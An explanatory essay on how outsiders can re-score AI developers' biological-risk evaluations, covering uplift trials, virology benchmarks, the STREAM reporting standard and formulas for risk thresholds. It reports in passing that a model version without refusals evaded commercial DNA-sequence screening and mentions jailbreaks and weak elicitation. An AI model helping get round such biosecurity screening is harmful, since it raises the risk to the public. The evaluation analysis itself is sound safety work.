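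In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A low score on a rule-out test can show that a model is below a threshold, because a model with the dangerous capability should do well on it. A rule-in test can show that a model has crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests can only rule a capability out, because ruling one in usually requires a trial with human participants, which is much harder to run.

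Most tests measure something an attacker needs but that isn't enough for an attack. Building a virus requires knowing the answers to basic questions about viruses, but many people who know them couldn't build one. Suppose that before testing there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass a quiz 95% of the time and a harmless one 60% of the time. Failing the quiz would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to 3%, while passing would raise it only to 28%.

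Some of Anthropic's tests have separate cut-offs for ruling a capability out and ruling it in. In its long virology tasks, a model has to plan how to acquire a pathogen from beginning to end. A score below 50% rules the ASL-3 capability out, a score above 80% counts towards ruling it in, and anything in between calls for more evidence. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic correctly described Sonnet 4 as below the rule-in threshold, but neither score was low enough to rule the capability out. Anthropic also relied on the other tests when it cleared Sonnet 4.

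A rule-out test stops being useful once models pass it. On a set of virology questions with images, Anthropic had used the experts' average score of 22.1% as its cut-off. By May 2025, even its previous model had exceeded that score. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models scored well above experts on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk. That leaves developers with slow and expensive tests, which few had run. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic.

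Ruling out a dangerous capability also depends on elicitation, because a test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. When Anthropic writes that it can "confidently" place a model below a threshold, it is relying on its belief that it tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, and an outsider can't tell from the score whether it did.

If a model no longer passes a rule-out test when the ministry's scientist applies a stricter cut-off, the result removes the evidence that the model is safe without proving that it is dangerous. She must then decide what to do about a model that nobody has cleared.

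### Safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without being sure that the model needed them. It was confident that the model was below the ASL-4 threshold, which concerned help to state weapons programmes, but could not rule out the ASL-3 capability of significantly helping people with basic technical training. The RSP allowed this precaution, and Anthropic said that acting early would let it test and improve the protections before they became essential. It reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

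In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and uses software for its user, as High in biology. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity. It made both decisions as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

A developer can be right to take precautions even if the model later proves harmless, just like the ministry that would restrict a model at a 10% chance of danger. But developers rarely state the lowest probability of danger at which they would act. Anthropic's policy defines neither "sufficiently far below" nor "significantly". The first phrase may affect more decisions, since models will often be near a threshold before anyone can show that they have crossed it.

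A stricter re-scoring can also achieve less when the developer has already taken precautions. If the scientist concludes that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold, she disagrees with Anthropic about the model, but Anthropic has already done what she would ask for.

### Anthropic's bioweapons-acquisition trial

Anthropic based its decision on Opus 4 partly on a human uplift study. It hired participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, in groups of 8 to 10, and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Participants could use any software but got no guidance on how to use it. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that covered the main steps. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for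 dangerous abilities, says it chose the internet as the baseline to compare Claude with the most accessible alternative.

| Group | Average score | Difference from control | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 17 points | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 38 points | 2.53 |

The ratios come from Anthropic, and dividing the rounded averages gives almost the same figures. They compare rubric scores, so 2.53 doesn't mean that two and a half times as many people could have built a weapon. Every participant made critical errors, so if the scientist counted only plans without one, each group would have a success rate of zero and there would be no uplift to report.

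Anthropic judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk "at acceptable levels", while a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would create significant additional risk. It attributes these cut-offs to its threat analysis, which the system card doesn't reproduce. It adds that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also requires materials, persistence and practical skill, and that it kept a similar cut-off for the written test to be conservative. That reasoning is sound if models help more with writing than with laboratory work, as the contrast between the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues suggests. But it explains only why Anthropic didn't raise the cut-off for a written test, not why it chose 2.8 rather than 2 or 3.5.

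If "raw uplift" means the difference between the groups, no model could have reached either upper cut-off in this trial, however dangerous it was. With the control group at 25%, the ratio can't exceed 4 and the difference can't exceed 0.75. Anthropic classes the trial among the few tests able to rule a capability in, but on this reading it could at most fail to rule the capability out.

Claude Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 is below the lower cut-off of 2.8, so the model would be cleared under a literal reading. Anthropic instead judged the result "sufficiently close" that it couldn't rule out the ASL-3 capability, and it cleared Sonnet 4 at 1.70. In practice, it treated some ratio between 1.70 and 2.53 as the point where concern begins, although it also used other tests for both decisions. The next table shows the results of applying a mechanical rule, including for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 (1.53).

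| Cut-off | Sonnet 3.7 (1.53) | Sonnet 4 (1.70) | Opus 4 (2.53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| 2 | Not reached | Not reached | Reached |
| 2.5 | Not reached | Not reached | Reached |
| 2.8 (Anthropic's lower cut-off) | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| 5 (Anthropic's upper cut-off) | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Someone who would act when a model doubles novices' scores would have made the same decisions as Anthropic for all three models, but with a threshold of a 50% increase, they would have wanted ASL-3 protections one generation earlier. Third parties can work this out from two averages, so the trial is one of the easier published results to re-score.

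She should still be careful with the second decimal place. The description of the trial doesn't define "± 13". If it is the standard deviation (the typical spread between participants) and each group had nine people, the 95% range for the ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4. Only Opus 4's range includes 2.8, which would support Anthropic's decision to treat the two models differently. If "± 13" is instead the standard error (the uncertainty in the average), both ranges are much wider and include 2.8.

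When a ratio is based on so few people, one person's score can also change it substantially. Opus 4 would have reached exactly 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. In a group of nine, one participant scoring about 23 points lower would have made that difference.

The Sonnet 3.7 figure comes from an earlier round of the same trial, but Anthropic reports it under a rubric that Deloitte updated after that round. Anthropic was evidently able to re-score its own earlier trial when the rubric changed.

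Uplift ratios have not risen steadily in later trials. A third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, hugobowne's *Section 2*, gives average scores in a virology trial of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for people using the model. The ratio is about 2.5, almost the same as for Opus 4, but the task was different, so this doesn't show that progress had stopped. Developers can't simply apply one trial's cut-off to the next, because the control score limits how high the ratio can go. With a control score of 0.27, the ratio can't exceed 3.7, so even a much more capable model could not raise it much further.

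### The judgement on Mythos 5

By June 2026, Anthropic's difficult decision had shifted from CB-1, which concerns novices, to CB-2. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, as it had with many earlier models. Its summary states that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold but that, without safeguards, it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true because CB-2 requires the model to replace scarce experts, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 mainly makes them faster and more likely to succeed.

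The evidence was mixed. In one exercise, six biologists with PhDs each worked with a language-model expert and used Mythos 5. Each team had 16 hours to design a defence for crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic calls this its strongest single sign of CB-2 capability.

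The exercise is suggestive but small. If all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, so the result is consistent with the model having removed the specialists' advantage. But no team worked without the model, so nobody knows how large that advantage would have been on this task.

On the other side, five teams of three people used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and examination found critical gaps in every plan. Expert testers found that the model rarely produced ideas they considered new, was too optimistic, and sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic regarded these weaknesses in ideas and judgement as the most disqualifying. It also noted that it couldn't test any of the designs in a laboratory.

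Suppose a state laboratory has a 10% chance of developing a new weapon with its own experts, and a 20% chance if they also have Mythos 5. The model does not replace the experts, so it is below CB-2, but it doubles the risk from that laboratory. A reader concerned with the likelihood of an attack would act on that increase, while one who sees the shortage of experts as the world's real protection would wait until the model could replace them. Anthropic's wording reflects the second view, but further test results could not show that this view is right.

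How much expertise the model can replace also matters. Anthropic thinks the model may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, but CB-2 concerns the whole path from design to use. Help in one area could still be enough for a laboratory that lacks only one kind of expert.

Anthropic also applied different burdens of proof to the two thresholds. It would treat a model this strong as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. For CB-2, its verdict was "not crossed", even though it placed the model "near the border" and described the verdict as much less clear than for earlier models. A model near the border would hardly count as sufficiently far below the threshold under the rule Anthropic had used for Opus 4.

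The wording had changed as well. The corresponding threshold that Frontier Model Forum recorded in May 2025 covered substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes, and one of its examples was "substantially accelerating existing processes". Mythos 5 comes close to that description, since Anthropic believes it can probably accelerate expert teams. By June 2026 the wording required substitution instead. Anthropic lists a revision of its threshold for novel weapons that took effect on 26 May, two weeks before the system card appeared. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaced that version in July. The newer wording may describe the danger better, but verdicts from 2025 and 2026 are based on different criteria.

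Anthropic restricted Fable 5's release even though the threshold was judged "not crossed". It added classifiers that block frontier research in biology and planned to give vetted researchers access to the full model. It kept its existing ASL-3 security, but conceded that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. The classifiers also blocked some legitimate requests. *'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% to reduce these false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

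### Intermediate warning levels or a few firm thresholds

Between CB-1 and CB-2, Anthropic decided case by case. Some people would rather have it commit in advance to intermediate warning levels, each with its own safeguards.

The argument for such levels starts from the fact that no responsible company will test whether its model can take a team all the way to a working weapon. The evidence that a model has crossed a threshold like CB-2 is therefore always incomplete, while a single missing step is enough to support "not crossed". A company can keep reaching that verdict in good faith while its models remove one obstacle after another.

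An intermediate level would cover a single obstacle and be based on something the company can measure, such as how many hours a task takes or how often an expert has to correct the model. For example, a company could commit to restricting advanced biology once generalists with its model match specialists on a set planning task. The exercise with the six teams would probably have triggered that restriction. Anthropic introduced a similar restriction anyway, but voluntarily, which left it free to loosen the filters in August. With a published level, outsiders could have checked whether the looser filters still met the commitment.

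Frontier Model Forum notes that several developers already use tiers, so that some safeguards apply well before risk becomes intolerable. In its compilation, Microsoft's medium, high and critical levels distinguish "some assistance" from "meaningful uplift" and from a model that "significantly lowers the barriers" to an attack. None of these phrases is defined, so the company has more places to exercise discretion than it would with a single undefined threshold.

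People who prefer a few firm thresholds worry that a series of small increases can hide the crossing of an important line. Anthropic raised this problem in 2025 about a creative biology test for which it had no clear cut-off and compared each model with the previous one. It therefore declined to treat the result as strong evidence for ruling out ASL-4. A ladder of warning levels could also hide a crossing if each step seemed only slightly worse than the last.

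Fewer thresholds are also easier to share between companies. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that outsiders can audit, because a developer with weak triggers puts pressure on its competitors to weaken theirs. In cybersecurity, they consider this feasible for OpenAI's High threshold, which resembles Google DeepMind's, but not for OpenAI's Critical threshold, which has no counterpart at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. If every company invented its own intermediate levels, more thresholds would lack counterparts.

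A firm promise is also easier to enforce in public than a promise to use good judgement, because outsiders can check whether it was kept. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the company's current policy contained no public definition of ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the levels now referred to sets of safeguards.

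A company can abandon even a firm written promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises people relied on and made future coordination between companies and governments harder. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, was less critical in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. Both reactions suggest that a company should promise only what it would do under competition, and that a modest restriction at an early warning level is more likely to meet that standard than a complete halt at a distant one.

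For re-scoring, the number of levels matters less than whether each has a measurement and a stated response. "Functionally substitute" is a single firm threshold, but an outside scientist can't recalculate anything with it. If a company promised to restrict access once generalists with its model reached 90% of specialists' scores, she could use the published scores to check whether the model would meet a 75% threshold instead.

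## Checking whether a published report can be re-scored

Many model reports omit the score or information needed to interpret it. Before calculating anything, the scientist at the health ministry should check the report for the nine items in this table.

| What to find | What she can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The claim: what the company concludes, and about which threat scenario | Tell which capability threshold the results concern |
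| The test that supports the claim | Tell which result would have to change to overturn the verdict |
| The cut-off, and whether the company chose it before the test | Check whether the company followed its own rule |
| The sample size: questions, participants and repeated runs | Estimate how much of the result could be chance |
| The uncertainty around the score | Tell a clear result from a borderline one |
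| The baseline | Calculate uplift, or compare the model with experts |
| The grading method | Judge whether another grader or answer format would change the score |
| The elicitation | Judge how far the score may understate the model's ability |
| Whether safeguards were on | Separate what the model can do from what it refuses to do |

Anyone re-scoring a report should first find its claim, then the evidence for that claim. Epoch AI counted ten tests of biological risk in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. If a verdict depends on only two or three of that many tests, re-scoring the others won't change it.

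If a report omits the company's cut-off, a third party can still apply her own. A missing sample size is a bigger problem when the score is near her cut-off. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and her cut-off is 70%. With 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 64%, so the model is below her cut-off. With 50 questions, the interval is about 46% to 74%, so she can't tell whether the model is below it.

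A third party can fill some gaps in a published report from other sources. The paper that introduced a benchmark often gives the number of questions and the scores of human experts, though the third party has to check that the company used the same version of the test. Information about elicitation and safeguards usually has to come from whoever ran the test.

### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned a similar checklist into *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. Three of them separately extended an earlier checklist by co-author Luca Righetti, then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people tried a late draft on two recent model reports to check whether different readers would give similar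 marks.

The standard has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | Example of what a report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of attacker and the capability that the test concerns |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions and how graders marked the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version of the model and the safeguards active during the test |
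| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, with its uncertainty |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores, and the qualifications of the people tested |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The results that would have led to a different conclusion |

A report gets 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 if it meets only a stated minimum, and 0 otherwise. On cut-offs, for example, the minimum is to state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For the full point, the report must also give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, justify them, and state whether the company set them before or after the test. Only information in the report counts, so a company gets no credit for expert scores that readers could look up in the benchmark's original paper. It can get credit for details it withholds as dangerous if it shows them to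 an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

STREAM measures how well a company has described its tests, so a report on a poor test or a dangerous model can still score well.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that an outside scientist can re-score the result. A report can satisfy all the criteria on performance without listing results question by question, so she may only be able to change the cut-off. She also can't use details that only a government institute has seen. But a report loses points if it doesn't predict how models will perform in the near future, even though re-scoring doesn't require such a prediction. She should therefore check each criterion and ignore the total.

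One of the most useful criteria for a third party re-scoring a report concerns whether it gives average scores, best scores or both. McCaslin and colleagues expect both to be informative in most cases, because a single dangerous answer can matter even if the typical answer is harmless. In their invented example, a model averages 47.3% over several runs and scores 68.8% in its best run. With a threshold of 60%, the verdict depends on which figure the company reports.

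### What three reports from 2025 contained

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. Two of the researchers marked most of the tests independently, and all three settled disagreements together. They let the companies comment before finalising the marks. All three had helped to write STREAM, so the comparison wasn't independent of the standard, and they conceded that reasonable people could mark some criteria differently.

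The comparison has only 23 criteria, presumably because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. Sixteen of the 23 were each met at least partly by at least one report for at least one test, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven, even partly.

Individual tests scored much lower than this combined figure. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best-described test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. The companies also omitted different information. For versions of the same virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

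None of the three reports contained an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. The missing example matters most for private tests. Anthropic used 33 unpublished questions about biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether these required facts or plans. A reader could apply a stricter cut-off to that score but wouldn't know what a model has to do to pass. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also recommends including an example, with hazardous details removed.

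Nobody appears to have published a STREAM assessment of newer reports. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) surveyed developers' disclosures in November 2025 and found details of test set-ups, baselines and cut-offs in Anthropic's report, but it didn't grade those disclosures by STREAM's criteria. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but Epoch AI noticed that OpenAI's section on biological risk was much shorter for o3 than for its earlier model o1.

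### Whether the results support the companies' claims

A company can describe a test well without explaining why the results show that its model is safe. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that this missing explanation was the main fault in all three companies' reports.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. It reported four biological tests of o3. OpenAI said the first test was reaching saturation, and o3 matched or beat the experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put the model just below the threshold, or what results would have put it above.

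Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't consistently or completely help people through the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. DeepMind published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests but compared them only with those of its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini outscored the experts on three tests and may have matched them on the other three. DeepMind's conclusion might still have been right, but a reader who thinks matching experts is dangerous would have wanted to see that comparison.

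Anthropic's clearest omission was in cybersecurity. It treated performance on three simulated computer networks as a key indicator of catastrophic risk, but reported only that Claude Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" on them than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three. Without a score for Opus 4, readers can't compare its performance with a cut-off.

Stein-Perlman also suspected weak elicitation. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR, an independent evaluator, had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, so something other than weak elicitation may explain the gap, but Anthropic didn't say what. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of this kind rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated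 the result allowing the model several attempts.

None of the companies appears to have replied publicly. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post defended the high cut-offs, arguing that benchmarks don't test long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can do very well on them and still be of little practical use. That could be true, but a company that relies on this argument should include it in the report so that others can judge it. Reed and colleagues also partly defended the companies, saying that developers may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a fixed formula. They said developers could still publish in advance an indicative, non-binding set of results that would worry them.

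The criticism of the explanations is convincing, since the STREAM comparison found the same gap by a more systematic method. But this doesn't show that the models were dangerous. Epoch AI reviewed eight developers' biological tests and complained that outsiders mostly had to take the companies' word. It still considered Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4 largely justified, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger.

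OpenAI's advice on reporting has since improved. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) recommends that reports state the claim, the exact system tested, the safeguards, the budget, the elicitation and the checks for invalid results. These recommendations cover most of the scientist's list, but OpenAI addressed the playbook to outside evaluators and didn't promise to follow it in its own reports.

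Less than three weeks after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly. Anyone re-scoring the report should therefore note the date of the version they used. OpenAI also warns that scores in its older reports are generally not comparable with the new ones, because it changes its questions, graders and policies. To check whether a newer model has crossed a cut-off that an older one hadn't, a re-scorer should take both scores from the same report.

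### Results with and without safeguards

Testing a model with safeguards on shows roughly what an ordinary user would get from it, while testing without them shows what an attacker could get by stealing its weights or by finding a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round its training to refuse. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should publish both sets of results.

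They illustrated this with four models. Since they had no access to versions without safeguards, they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
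| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Their cut-offs, which they call arbitrary, were 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. GPT-4o exceeded both. o1 exceeded only the knowledge cut-off, so they considered it safe to offer online as long as nobody could steal its weights. With a knowledge cut-off of 50%, the same condition would apply to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a compliance cut-off of 10%, a reader couldn't reach a verdict on three of the models, because their compliance is reported only as "below 15%", which could mean 3% or 14%.

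The two kinds of test can give opposite results. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, tests models for biological risk. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task in which a model has to design genetic sequences that get past the screening used by companies that sell DNA. The version that OpenAI planned to release refused. A version without trained refusals evaded a commercial screening program on most attempts, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. The first result is relevant to readers worried about ordinary customers, and the second to readers worried about theft of the model.

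If a company tested only the version with safeguards, the scientist might try to estimate the model's underlying ability by excluding refusals from the score. SecureBio's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows two problems with this. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of a test on dangerous human pathogens and beat GPT-5.5 on the rest, but the few questions it answered may have been easier than those it refused. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then largely completed it. On one protein-design task, it began every run with a refusal and still earned points, so excluding refusals would have left no results.

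Removing safeguards can also lower a score. McCaslin and colleagues point to two chemical and biological tests on which OpenAI's o1 did better with safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also damages other abilities. In such cases, the higher score is the better estimate of what an attacker could get from the model.

The safeguards need their own threshold, and *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether they work. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological requests and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk requests. A ministry would reject these safeguards if it required a 90% refusal rate for high-risk requests, but accept them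 if it required only a simple majority.

### The Virology Capabilities Test under three cut-offs

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test shows how much a verdict can depend on the cut-off. It has 322 questions about problems that arise in virology laboratories, and 221 of them include an image. Virologists wrote the questions from their own experience, other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

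Anthropic used the expert average of 22.1% as a cut-off. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that this average comes from virologists who each answered only questions chosen to match their declared specialities. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full test with images. OpenAI had switched off its biological filters, and the model refused no questions. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored about 54%.

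Before comparing 52% with 22%, the scientist has to check that the people and the models took the same form of the test. The experts took the multiple-response form, which SecureBio recommends and which requires selecting every correct statement. The single-answer form, which requires picking only one, is much easier. OpenAI's o3 report used the single-answer form on an early set of questions and gave 59% for both o3 and o1. When SecureBio tested them on the multiple-response form, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, as Reed and colleagues point out. Comparing o3's 59% with the experts' 22.1% would make its score look 2.7 times as high as theirs, when on the same form it was about twice as high. SecureBio doesn't name the form it used for GPT-5.5, but it was almost certainly multiple-response, since the report describes its question tests as either multiple-response or open-answer.

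The next table applies three cut-offs. "Reached" means only that the test no longer rules the capability out.

| Model | Score | Experts it beat | Average expert (22.1%) | Best expert | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 75% | Reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% | Reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% | Reached | Not reached | Not reached |
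| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | All | Reached | Reached | Not reached |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | All | Reached | Reached | Not reached |

The average expert's score is a sensible threshold for someone who thinks novices fail because they have no virologist to ask. Models reached that threshold in February 2024, when Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best expert's score suits someone who worries about teams that already employ good virologists and would gain only from better advice than those virologists can give.

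A cut-off of 90% is harder to defend, because a model that gives better answers than every virologist SecureBio tested could still fall below it. It may also be unreachable, since the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio found some questions on which models consistently disagree with the key. The cut-off might make sense for the claim that a novice could follow a model's advice without ever checking it.

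The scientist needs only the total scores to apply the first and third cut-offs. Total scores are not enough for the best-expert cut-off, because the experts answered different questions and their scores are not on a common scale. An expert who got 12 out of 20 on an easy set scored 60%, but GPT-5.5 might have got 15 of the same 20. SecureBio compared models with experts set by set, but published only the percentage of experts that each model beat. To check that comparison, or to require that a model beat the best expert by some margin, she would need item-level data showing every expert's and every model's result on each question.

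A reader would also want item-level data because the best score in a group is partly luck. If 30 equally good virologists each answer 20 questions, with a 22% chance of getting any one right, the top scorer will get 40% or more about four times out of five. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 outperformed all the experts on another of its tests, but a chart caption mentions an exception, an expert who had answered only two questions. With item-level data, a reader could decide how many questions an expert must answer to be included in the comparison.

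SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, from at least ten runs. A margin that small probably covers only the variation between runs on the same questions. If the 322 questions are a sample of the problems that virologists meet, the 95% range could be as wide as 46.5% to 57.5%. That range is still far above the average expert and far below 90%, so neither verdict changes. But GPT-5.6 Sol leads by only about two points, or roughly six questions. Readers would need item-level data to tell whether it improved across the whole test or on a few questions of one kind.

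## Setting a threshold of one's own

A scientist who replaces a company's threshold with her own has to defend the new number. She can easily compare a published score with that of the average or best virologist, but neither comparison accounts for how many people an attack might kill. To justify a threshold by its consequences, she can decide how much extra harm she would tolerate and work out how much uplift would cause it.

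### From tolerated harm to a threshold ratio

The expected annual harm is the number of attempts in a year (N) times the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) times the harm from each success (h). In a hypothetical example, 10 groups a year try to start an outbreak, each has a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. Without the model, the expected harm is 10 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 100 deaths a year. This is an average, and most years would have no successful attack.

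If the model multiplies the probability of success by u and changes nothing else, the expected harm rises from N × P × h to u × N × P × h. The extra harm is (u − 1) × N × P × h. Let T be the most extra harm per year that the scientist would tolerate. Setting the extra harm equal to T gives her threshold ratio, u*:

u* = 1 + T / (N × P × h)

If she would tolerate 100 extra deaths a year, u* is 1 + 100/100 = 2, so she would object to a model that more than doubles attackers' chances. If she would tolerate only 50, u* is 1.5.

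The ratio depends heavily on the harm that would happen anyway. With T still at 100 deaths, u* is 11 if the expected harm without the model is 10 deaths a year, and 1.1 if it is 1,000. For this reason, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that tolerated increases should be stated in absolute terms. They note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

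The formula also assumes that the model changes only P. If the model led five more groups to try, expected harm with it would be 150 × u deaths. The scientist's limit is 200 deaths (the original 100 plus the 100 she tolerates), so u* would fall from 2 to 1.33.

She can't take T directly from another industry. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of safety rules in which the accepted annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. In the invented example, 100 extra deaths a year means a 10% annual chance of one more successful attack, which is 100,000 times the most lenient limit in the survey. If she adopted that limit, u* would be 1.00001, and no trial could detect so small an effect. The industrial limits also apply to particular activities, while her calculation covers attackers everywhere. Koessler and colleagues suspect that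 AI will need its own comparison of costs and benefits, because its benefits may not resemble any other industry's.

She also has to decide whether T covers one kind of attack or several. US regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced the three limits with a single one of 100 in a million. If her 100 deaths must cover four equally important kinds of biological attack, each gets 25, and u* for this one falls to 1.25.

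Some people will object to using an average at all. A one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths have the same expected harm, but many would consider the second worse. The Dutch nuclear regulator requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be 100 times less likely. A reader who agrees should choose a smaller T for larger outbreaks.

### The cost of error

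Even with u* settled, the scientist won't know exactly how much uplift a model gives. She can decide whether to add safeguards using the rule that distinguished the company from the ministry in the discussion of Jeffrey. Let q be the probability that the uplift exceeds u*, c the loss from adding safeguards that turn out to be needless, and L the net loss from omitting safeguards that were needed. She should add safeguards when q is greater than c / (c + L).

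As before, she should act when the probability is above 50% if the two errors are equally bad (L = c), and when it is above 10% if omitting needed safeguards is nine times as bad as the other error (L = 9c). The next section estimates such probabilities from trial data.

L is a net loss because even needed safeguards cost money and cause inconvenience. If the safeguards cost 10 million dollars a year and prevent harm worth 100 million, L is 90 million, or 9c. Safeguards that prevent harm worth ten times their cost are therefore worth having at a 10% chance of danger.

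T is the harm she would accept if she knew the facts, while the ratio of L to c determines how sure she must be before she acts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises leaving a margin of safety for uncertain estimates. That is sensible, but if she lowers u* from 2 to 1.5 because she is uncertain and also acts at a 10% probability instead of 50%, she counts the same caution twice.

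The rule is flawed because it treats every uplift above u* as equally bad. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of multiplying success by 20 and otherwise does nothing, while another has a 15% chance of multiplying it by 2.1. With u* at 2 and a required probability of 10%, she would restrict only the second. But in the invented scenario, the first would cause an average of 95 extra deaths a year, and the second about 17. A second threshold, such as acting on a 1% chance of a tenfold uplift, would catch the first model.

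### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

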